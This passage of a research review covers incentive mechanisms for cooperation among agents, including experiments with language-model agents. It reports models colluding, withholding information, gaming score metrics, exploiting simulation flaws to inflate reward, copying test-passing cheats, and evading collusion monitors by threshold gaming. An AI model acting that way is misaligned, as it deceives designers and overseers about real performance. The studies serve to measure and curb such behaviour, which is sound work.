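With k = 0.2 and three others who each defect half the time, the difference is 0.3. It stays positive as long as anyone might defect, so agents learn to leave the punishing to others. Researchers call this a *second-order social dilemma*, because the first dilemma is whether to cooperate and the second is whether to give up reward to enforce it.

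The paper's remedy is to encourage agents that act alike to reward and punish alike, so that a cooperator is less likely to leave all the punishing to other cooperators. This helped cooperation emerge in simulations. But if the encouragement is only a term in the training signal, an owner whose agent pays to punish others can save money by deleting that term.

### Sharing a fixed part of every reward

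Parties can avoid deciding who pays for each action by agreeing to share their earnings before the game starts. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) ask how much they need to share. In the simplest version, each of n players keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so player i ends up with

r′ᵢ = s·rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ.

Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma pass on a fraction q = 1 − s of their payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating still yields 2, because each player passes on 2q and receives 2q, while defecting yields 3(1 − q). Against a defector, cooperating yields 3q, the player's share of the other's 3, while defecting yields 1. At q = ⅓, the two actions yield the same payoff in each case, so cooperation is a best reply to either action. If q is slightly higher, cooperation is strictly better.

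The share of their rewards that players must pass to each other depends on the payoffs. In Willis and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1, each player needs to pass on only a quarter.

At q = ⅓, an agent keeps two thirds of its own payoff and receives one third of the other's, so it gives the other's payoff half as much weight as its own, as with prosocial rewards at w = ½. But shared earnings are real money, so an owner who has signed the agreement has no reason to retrain its agent.

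Agreements of this kind can resolve every social dilemma that meets Willis and colleagues' definition, in which each act of cooperation raises the players' total payoff. If all n players share all their rewards equally, each receives 1/n of the total and wants to maximise that total. Players can often keep much more than 1/n of their own rewards and still have reason to cooperate, especially if they share only with those whose actions affect them. In Willis and colleagues' example, three players form a ring, and cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the next player's by 3. If each player shares equally with the other two, it must give up two fifths of its reward. If each shares only with the player whose cooperation benefits it, a quarter is enough. A linear program can find the arrangement that lets players keep the most.

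Owners can sign such an agreement once, without listing every action and its price. But they have to reveal their earnings to each other, and an owner who reports only half their earnings passes on only half as much. Sharing also weakens the incentive to do things that benefit nobody else. For example, an owner would normally spend 0.8 outside the game to raise their own reward by 1, but not if they keep only two thirds of the extra reward.

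### A debt that nobody has to pay

A contract can require a payment only for defection. For example, a player who defects while the other cooperates might owe the cooperator a fixed amount. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | No contract | Debt of 1 | Debt of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row cooperates, column defects** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
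| **Row defects, column cooperates** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With a debt of 1, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 1 = 2, the same as cooperating. Cooperating against a defector yields 0 + 1 = 1, the same as defecting. Neither player can gain by defecting when the other cooperates, and when both cooperate, neither pays. The payoffs are the same as when each player shares a third of its reward.

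Indifferent players might still defect, so a slightly larger debt is safer. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a debt of 1.5, so a player gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. Both players would sign, because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it. An outside designer would have to pay 2 per round for the same outcome, because it can offer money but cannot make a defector pay.

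### Why the proposer wants the best total

Christoffersen and colleagues extend this idea to any Markov game in which all agents can see the full state. One agent proposes a contract, which may include a payment on signing as well as transfers that depend on states and actions. Every transfer goes from one agent to another, so no money enters or leaves the group. The contract binds everyone if all the other agents accept it; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

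Their theorem concerns *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which every agent's strategy remains its best choice from every point in the game onwards. This rules out threats an agent would not want to carry out. If the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every such equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why. The two agents can get at most 4 in total, and the agent that receives the proposal can get 1 by refusing, so the proposer can get at most 4 − 1 = 3. It can get 3 by proposing a large enough penalty for defection and a signing fee of 1, paid by the other agent. Both agents then cooperate, and the other agent is left with 2 − 1 = 1. A contract with a smaller total would give the proposer less than 3, because the other agent would still need at least 1 to accept, so the proposer's own interest leads it to the best total.

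The other agent gains nothing by accepting, so it might refuse. But if the proposer lowered the fee to 0.99, the other agent would strictly prefer to sign. Christoffersen and colleagues use this to prove that refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium. In longer games, a penalty equal to the most an agent could ever earn deters every deviation. With payoffs of up to 3 per round and a discount factor of 0.9, this penalty is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

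Penalising a deviation under the contract requires identifying the agent that deviated, but not always a record of every agent's actions. If each deviation leads to a recognisably different next state, the penalties can depend on the states alone.

The guarantee can fail if several agents take turns proposing. One agent may use its contract to steer the game into a position that gives that agent a better fallback when the next agent proposes.

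### Learning to write and accept contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five games. To keep learning manageable, they gave each contract a fixed form and one adjustable number. In Cleanup, the number was the payment an agent received for each piece of waste it removed, up to 0.2, and the other agents contributed equally to that payment. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster near other apples, the number was the fine for picking an apple with few other apples around it.

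Some bargains need a payment because one side would otherwise lose by agreeing. In a game called Emergency Merge, an ambulance approaches a merge behind a line of slower cars. Each step of delay costs the ambulance 100 and each car only 1, but the cars would still lose by giving way, so they would not promise to do it unpaid. Under the contract, when the ambulance merges, it pays each car behind it according to how far back the car is, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance.

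Agents that learned contracts and actions at the same time did well in the simpler games but struggled in the larger versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Early in training, no agent has learned how to respond to a contract, so a good contract can look bad. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. The agents first practise under randomly chosen contracts. The researchers then freeze the agents' behaviour under each contract while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept.

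With this procedure, contracts brought total rewards to at least the level of a centrally trained group in nearly all versions of the three more complicated games. The exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had so much space that they hardly faced a dilemma. In an investment game, the two-phase procedure did worse than central training, while agents that learned everything at once did about as well as central training. Agents that could only make gifts did much worse than agents with contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game.

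Central training is a fairly weak baseline to beat, because a central controller has to search over every combination of actions, and with eight agents it often fails to find the best one. The researchers also knew what was wrong in each game and built the remedy into the form of the contract, so the agents only had to find the right number. Language-model agents could write their own terms, but they would then have to find the remedy as well.

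### When promises need no acceptance

The signing stage matters because promises to pay each other for cooperating may not be enough to get players to cooperate. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows that such promises can fail even if everyone knows all the payoffs and a court enforces every promise for free.

In their example, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second is worth another 3 to each.

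| | Column contributes | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as not contributing, whatever the other does, and if both contribute, the payments cancel. But these promises are not an equilibrium, because if the column player still promises 2, the row player can do better by promising to pay the column player slightly more than 1 for every contribution *either* of them makes.

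The row player now does better by not contributing, because contributing would cost it 5 and trigger another payment to the column player. The column player still contributes, because the promised payment slightly more than covers its loss of 1. The row player ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, the column player gets slightly more than 0, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with two players, an outcome can last only if each player gets at least its *solo payoff*, the most it could secure if it alone made promises. Here each solo payoff is 3, because a player can pay the other 1 to contribute and keep the remaining 3 of its 4. The two players cannot both get 3 from a total of 4, so mutual contribution cannot last.

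In the standard prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, the solo payoff is 3 − 1 = 2. Mutual cooperation also gives each player 2, so unilateral promises can support it. The two games have the same dominant strategies, so a designer would need to know the size of the payoffs to predict whether promises will work. Promises can also make the outcome worse. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game with an efficient equilibrium that does not survive once the players can pay each other.

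Joint acceptance helps because it lets the proposer collect money. If a player can only promise payments, it profits by steering the other player's behaviour in its own favour, even if their combined payoff falls. Once it can also charge a signing fee, it profits most by making the combined payoff as large as possible. In the public-goods game, it could propose that both players contribute and charge a fee of 2. The other player would get 0, the same as with no contract, and the proposer would get 4 instead of 3.

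A signed contract must also withstand promises that the players make afterwards. Jackson and Wilkie suggest either forbidding further deals between the same parties or splitting the total payoff evenly in every outcome, as the debt of 1.5 does in the prisoner's dilemma. With an even split, neither player can gain by reducing the total.

Promises work much better with three or more players. A player can commit itself to cooperating by promising a large sum to each of the others if it defects. If there were only one other player, that player could cancel the commitment by promising the money back. With two others, a player who wanted to cancel it would have to promise back both sums but would receive only one. Two players can therefore often restore cooperation by having a third party with no stake in the game hold a bond, and a marketplace operator could fill that role.

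Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order in which players make promises matters little, as long as each can respond to the others. *Alternate contracts for side payments* extends their analysis to two players who take turns making offers, but finds that taking turns allows more efficient outcomes of a certain type.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

The contracts so far depend on what each player did, but a payer can often see only the result. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies a *principal* that pays an agent according to outcomes over a series of steps. The principal is an outsider and never charges the agent.

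In one of their examples, an agent can make an effort that costs it 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or make no effort and succeed 10% of the time. Success is worth about 1.56 to the principal. If the principal pays b for success, the agent makes the effort when

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b,

so b must be at least 1. The principal then pays 0.9 on average and keeps 0.5, compared with 0.16 if it offers nothing. If it could observe the effort, it would pay only 0.8. The extra 0.1 is the price of not being able to see what the agent did.

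With two such steps, the principal might threaten to offer no second contract if the first step fails. If the agent believed this, a first payment of 0.9 would be enough, because success would also bring it the second contract, which is worth 0.1 to it. But the principal would still earn more by offering the second contract after a failure, so the agent has no reason to believe the threat. Ivanov and colleagues look for equilibria that don't depend on such threats.

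Their algorithm alternates between finding the agent's best response to the current contracts and finding the principal's best contracts given that response. The last step of the game settles first, then the one before it, and so on, so a game with T steps takes at most T + 1 rounds.

Ivanov and colleagues also applied the approach to the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. A coin is worth 1 to the agent of the same colour and 0.2 to the other, so the total is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, which selfish learners don't do. The principal could see the agents' actions in this game. It applied k-implementation to a long series of decisions, looking for the smallest payments that would make following its recommendations each agent's best choice whatever the other did.

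The principal reached the best possible total by paying out just over 30% of the agents' combined rewards. New agents trained from scratch under the learned payment rule did about as well and followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations. A simpler scheme that paid out the same proportion of the total in every situation did much worse, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

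The payments are substantial, but they barely lower the principal's objective, which gives the agents' total reward ten times as much weight as the money paid out. Spending 30% of the total reward lowers the objective by only about 3%. A company that valued its own money as highly as the agents' rewards might settle for less cooperation.

### Enforcement, mistakes and refusals

No one has to pay for enforcement in these simulations. Christoffersen and colleagues' agents cannot break a contract, because the program changes their rewards directly. Willis and colleagues list ways to enforce agreements outside a simulation, including courts, reputation and *smart contracts*, which are programs that make a payment automatically when specified conditions are met. Agents might also submit programs that other agents can inspect before making a deal.

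Debts must be larger when enforcement is weak. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma has only a 50% chance of having to pay, the debt must be at least 2 instead of 1. The contract then does not deter an owner who cannot pay 2, unless both sides deposit the money in advance.

If the enforcer makes mistakes, players may owe payments that the contract was supposed to make unnecessary. Suppose the enforcer always recognises defection but mistakes cooperation for defection 10% of the time, independently for each player. A defector then escapes the debt whenever the enforcer also misjudges its partner, so the debt must rise to 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 to compensate. If two players always cooperate, one will still owe the other money in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of rounds. These payments even out over time, but owners who meet only once risk a loss that later rounds won't offset.

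Dividing the gains is another source of conflict. In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer takes all the gains and the others get only what they would have had without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer gets 3 and the other player gets 1. An owner who gains nothing from signing will refuse if reading the contract takes any effort, and every owner will want to be the proposer. A designer can limit the transfers to make the outcome fairer, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may reduce the total payoff.

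The right to refuse protects owners from bad contracts, but it also lets them free-ride on good ones. Suppose three owners can each pay 1 to create a benefit of 0.6 for every owner, including themselves. None will do this alone. If all three sign a contract to contribute, each gets 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8. If only two sign, each of them gets 0.2 and the third gets 1.2 without paying.

Under Christoffersen and colleagues' rule, one refusal cancels the whole contract, so an owner who stays out gets 0 and does better to sign. But once the third owner has refused, the other two would rather sign a smaller contract and get 0.2 than have no contract. If the third owner expects this, it will refuse. The designer would have to stop the other two from signing the smaller contract, even though it would benefit all three.

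## Experiments with language-model agents

The agents in the simulations described so far learned from scratch, using learning programs that the researchers chose. A *language-model agent* runs on a model such as GPT or Claude, which a company has already trained to read and write text. The agent reads the rules of a game or market in plain language and decides what to do. The experimenter usually uses the model as it is, much like a designer who deals with other people's agents, but still writes each agent's instructions, which would normally be the owner's job.

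In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found that nobody had yet substantially applied methods for learning incentives to language-model agents. By late 2026, researchers had tested contracts, mediators, fines, courts and bonuses on these agents. The gap has only partly closed, because these experiments mostly use written rules and agreements rather than incentive functions learned through training.

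### How closely the agents follow payoffs

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a game to measure whether agents respond to incentives. The game is about *moral hazard*, the temptation to skimp on effort that mainly helps others. An agent can earn 0.35 by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee k to discover which of another agent's options is unsafe. If it helps, the team succeeds and earns 1 in total, of which the agent receives a share α. The agent earns more by helping when α exceeds 0.35 + k. With a fee of 0.10, its share must exceed 0.45.

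Three models switched very close to this point. The table shows how often they helped, pooled over nine different fees.

| | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| **Nemotron-3 Ultra** | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

Claude Fable 5, by contrast, helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, although it always identified the higher payoff when asked. In some of its explanations, it acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent safe. Paying this agent to help would mostly waste money. But when Malenfant replaced the scripted partner with a second copy of the model, Fable 5 helped in only 6% of cases at a fee of 0.15, so how often it helped depended on the setting.

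Other models withheld help that they could have given at no loss to themselves. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model tasks that required information held by other copies. Sending information carried no penalty, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as perfect play would have, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. o3 reached 95% when a program answered all requests automatically, but only 15% when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, so its main failing was not sending what others needed.

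A small bonus for each truthful reply got the models that withheld information to share more of it. The bonus only had to break a tie, since a sender's own payoff was the same whether or not it shared the information. The small bonus α in steering serves the same purpose.

### Mediators and other remedies

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies for social dilemmas using the same six agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times under each remedy, except in the reputation systems, where partners changed at random. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

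The four games included a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. In a public goods game, each of three players could give up 1 to provide 0.5 to every player, including itself. In a trust game, one player decided whether to invest while the other decided whether to share the returns. The second player always earned more by keeping the returns, so the first did better not to invest.

The last game was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. Naming $4 against $5 therefore earns $6, and naming $3 against $4 earns $5. Players who follow this reasoning to the end both name $2, though they could have had $5 each by both naming $5.

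Two of the remedies rely on future rounds. Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what happened in the last three. If a player's partner in the prisoner's dilemma would respond to any defection by defecting from then on, the player's expected total payoff is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 from always cooperating and 3 + 0.8 × 1/(1 − 0.8) = 7 from defecting from the start. Under *reputation*, partners change every round, and each player sees its new partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

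The third remedy was a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions, and the fourth was mediation. A *mediator* is a third party that players can ask to act for them, and it announces in advance what it will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player's payoffs are then as follows:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
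|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than acting directly, and it is strictly better if the other player delegates too. Nobody has to pay anything. The mediator needs power only over the players who delegate, but their owners have to trust it to act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz, who developed k-implementation, also studied mediators.

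Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these remedies can in principle sustain cooperation. For any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game, each remedy has an equilibrium that gives the players the same payoffs as that outcome. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of further rounds, and the simpler reputation system has a slightly weaker guarantee. In the proof, players follow a plan that produces the better outcome, and all return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates from the plan. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theorem does not predict what agents will do.

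### Which remedies worked

For contracts and mediators, each agent first wrote a proposal. The agents then voted, approving as many proposals as they liked, and a program picked the one with the most votes. Finally, each agent decided whether to accept the winning contract or delegate to the winning mediator.

The table gives average payoffs over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

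| Remedy | All six agents equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.23 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's own record** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, only the older GPT-4o cooperated much, and the others took advantage of it. The four remedies have similar theoretical guarantees, so the large differences in their results must come from how well the agents used them.

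Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. Mediation came second because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when a sound mediator was available.

The agents handled reputation badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They also did better when further rounds were less likely, although this should have given them less reason to cooperate. More information about the past reduced cooperation, so a detailed rating system for such agents may produce less cooperation than a simple one.

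The right-hand column comes from a calculation rather than further play. The calculation starts with equal numbers of each agent and repeatedly increases the share of those that earn more than average, for 1,000 steps. This roughly models owners who switch to whichever agent earns most. Switching eliminates the agents that cooperate when there is no remedy, but with a remedy it eliminates agents that turn down good deals or defect when doing so lowers their own earnings, and cooperation becomes almost complete.

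The result is encouraging, but owners in the calculation can choose only from six fixed agents. A real owner could also rewrite its agent's instructions to exploit the others.

Payoffs under contracts were high on average but unevenly divided. The version of Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting. An owner might reasonably refuse to send such an agent into negotiations, even if contracts increase the total payoff.

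### Agreements that take time to make

In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the agents agree on one contract and then play, but agents in a market may have to negotiate a new contract for every trade. Ng and Shen (2026) simulated such a market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, with 18 traders all running on DeepSeek-V3.

Each trader could make one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit of the other two goods that it consumed. A trader that made two units and exchanged each for a unit it needed netted 6 − 2 = 4. But a trader could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Traders were told to care only about their own total, and could exchange messages in every version of the market.

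The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added 4 hostile traders after round 50, 4 more after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The hostile traders followed a fixed program that always cheated. The table gives the average gain of the honest traders, added up over the rounds.

| Rules added to the market | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds | Difference from messages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 1,556 | +29% |
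| **Freedom to drop and replace partners** | 339 | 1,352 | +12% |
| **Automatic regulator with fines** | 318 | 1,288 | +7% |
| **None (messages alone)** | 318 | 1,209 | |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 1,130 | −7% |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 1,105 | −9% |
| **Courts** | 206 | 852 | −30% |
| **Sanctions by other traders** | 189 | 685 | −43% |

Traders did fairly well with messages alone, unlike the agents in one-shot games. The traders met the same neighbours repeatedly and could see how each had behaved, so new rules had to improve on a market that already had some of the benefits of repetition.

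Contracts slowed trading. A trader had to propose terms, wait for a signature and then deliver, and many proposals were refused or went unanswered. Traders completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6. Mediation took one step, had no fee and prevented cheating whenever both sides delegated.

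Under the sanctions rule, a trader could spend 1 unit to make another lose 3. Ng and Shen blame the rule's poor result on the second-order dilemma, in which each trader leaves the punishing to others. This can't be the whole explanation, because the market did worse than with messages alone, and a rule that nobody used would not have made it worse. Sanctions did badly even in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile traders arrived. Each sanction destroys 4 units of value, so traders may have been punishing too often or punishing the wrong targets.

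Ng and Shen then tried to break mediation by introducing hostile traders that used a language model. They rewrote these traders' instructions six times. The most damaging version combined unverifiable insinuations about honest traders' motives with many tempting offers. It lowered honest traders' gains by 13.3%, but the market did not collapse.

Each condition had only one run, however, and the first set of attack instructions *raised* honest traders' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that those attackers accidentally made trading easier. The increase could also mean that chance variation is as large as the effect of the strongest attack. The small differences in the table are therefore weak evidence, though the poor results of courts and sanctions are harder to explain by chance.

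Contracts also need someone to interpret them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) have two agents cross a board on which each needs coloured chips that the other holds. The agents can negotiate a contract before they move. In one version, the agreement is turned into a list of transfers that a program carries out. In another, the conversation itself is the contract, and a separate language model judges at each turn whether it covers the proposed move. Wyse and colleagues report that contracts can produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Owners who use the plain-language version don't have to write code, but they have to accept that model's interpretation of what their agents meant.

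### Published penalties against collusion

Sometimes the designer wants agents not to cooperate, because their cooperation harms others. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms that each decide how much of two products to make, with prices falling as total output rises. Language-model agents in such markets tend to split the products between them, so that each firm dominates one and faces little competition.

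The experiment compared three versions of the market. In one, the agents pursued profit. In another, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division and applied a published schedule of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could lose access to the market for several rounds, and firms that returned to competing could earn relief. Each firm read a notice about its status every round.

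As with debts under weak enforcement, the penalty must be larger if the program is less likely to catch a firm. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding.

Each version had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how much more the firms divided the market than independent competitors would be expected to.

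| | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **No rules** | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| **Written ban** | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| **Published penalties** | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban had little overall effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. This is good evidence that a designer shouldn't rely on instructions that conflict with an agent's objective.

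These agents kept triggering penalties, although in theory a penalty that deters everyone never has to be applied. The program issued 427 fines, almost five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. Total profits were 16% lower than without rules. Firms would not volunteer for this scheme, so the designer needs legal authority or control of the marketplace to impose it.

Besides facing fines, firms under the penalty scheme got new feedback every round, whereas the written ban never changed, so some of the improvement may come from the feedback rather than the fines. The program checked for concentration and specialisation, which are also what the collusion score measures. Firms could in principle learn to spread their output just enough to avoid a penalty while keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such threshold gaming as a limitation.

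### Meeting the target without the intended behaviour

Malenfant's game shows how an agent can reach a target in an unintended way. The unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, though no agent was told this. Malenfant let the model Muse Spark 1.1 revise its own instructions between rounds to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid to look up the unsafe option fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned to avoid the option that looked most valuable, so it no longer needed anyone's help.

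This solution seems efficient only while conditions stay the same. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between attractiveness and danger, and to zero when he reversed it. A designer who pays only for good outcomes may therefore end up with agents that no longer do the checks the payments were meant to encourage.

Average reward alone can also be a poor guide to improving a group's welfare. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested language models that wrote programs to control ten agents in social dilemmas such as Cleanup. After each attempt, the model received either the average reward alone or that reward plus measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Adding these measures raised efficiency in Cleanup by 54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 20% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

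The sustainability and equality measures helped because the same low reward can have opposite causes. If too few agents clean, apples stop growing, and if too many clean, too few are left to pick the apples. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning and low equality suggests too much, so the model could tell which way to adjust.

Gallego saw no attempts to game the measures in these experiments. But when he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for weaknesses, it found five ways to alter the simulated world directly. These raised an agent's reward by up to 59 times while also improving the social measures. A designer who relied on those measures would have thought the community was thriving and might have rewarded the attacker. The attacks worked because the software let the agents' programs change the data behind the scores. Independent owners would have good reason to look for such flaws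 without being asked.

### Cheating that spreads after rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether refusing to reward a cheat stops others from copying it, as designers often assume. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited code written just to pass the tests and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

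Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid then had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the team's record also cheated.

In another experiment, agents saw a record in which an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author. This reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, but he also points out that the record shows them a method that passes the test. A "rejected" label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

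The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

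These results complicate the case for public records of misconduct, because agents can learn new ways to cheat from a shared archive of rejected work. The notices in the Cournot market informed firms of penalties without showing them a new way to cheat. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes an experiment to see whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

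Behaviour varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. He also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

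### Points in place of money

The agents in these experiments could not keep what they earned. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that a model cannot receive money and that nobody knows whether it would want any. An experiment with points therefore depends on the model acting as if the points had value. In their own test, agents had to earn credits to pay for their computing or face shutdown, and changing the description of the situation could alter their behaviour dramatically. They suggest rewarding models with tasks they seem to prefer, or training them to value a fictional currency.

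This problem is less serious for agents with owners, because the owner receives the money and the agent only has to pursue it as instructed. Malenfant's results suggest that some models do this very precisely. But Tewolde and colleagues told their agents to be selfish, as did Ng and Shen, whereas an owner might give vaguer instructions, such as to get a good deal and treat people fairly. Developers also replace models quickly. Tewolde and colleagues' agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may negotiate better or find more ways around a rule.

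As in the earlier simulations of contracts, Tewolde and colleagues' contracts and Ng and Shen's mediator cost nothing to run and never failed. A real mediator would need control over goods or accounts and would have to charge a fee. In Ng and Shen's market, each trader gains 2 from a completed exchange of one unit for another, so a fee above 2 would make mediation worthless to them.

No owner in these experiments could watch the results and change an agent's instructions. If owners in the contract games could do so, one who noticed that one proposal usually wins every vote could tell its agent to write a signing fee into each proposal and reject everyone else's. If all the owners did this, no contract would take effect and the agents would defect again.

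## What happened when incentives were applied to independent parties

Experimenters decide who takes part in a study, what the participants may do and when the study ends. Outside a study, parents, drivers and companies that face a real charge can ignore it, find a way round it or take the designer to court. The best-measured cases involve people and older kinds of software, because AI agents have only recently started to handle money.

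### A fine that increased lateness

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested a small fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but the parents' contract set no penalty for coming late. After counting late parents for four weeks, the researchers had six randomly chosen centres announce a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child still there after 4:10 p.m. The other four centres never had a fine. The six centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later without explanation, and the count continued for four more weeks.

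Teachers already recorded the names of late parents, and the centres added the fines to the monthly bill, so parents could not expect to go unnoticed. Lateness still doubled. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre per week.

| | Before the fine | First month of the fine | Whole period of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with a fine** | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
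| **Four centres without** | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Between the first month and the last, lateness rose in all six centres with a fine and in none of the other four. There are 210 ways to pick six centres out of ten, so if the fine had no effect, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres where lateness rose were exactly the six with a fine. This is strong evidence for such a small experiment, although the researchers left out two centres with incomplete records.

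Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. One is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would punish lateness. Suppose collecting a child late is worth 15 shekels to a parent who thinks it carries a 1% risk that the centre will expel the child, which would cost the family 2,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. When the centre introduces a 10-shekel fine, the parent infers that this is the only penalty and starts coming late. Once the fine is removed, the parent has even less reason to come on time.

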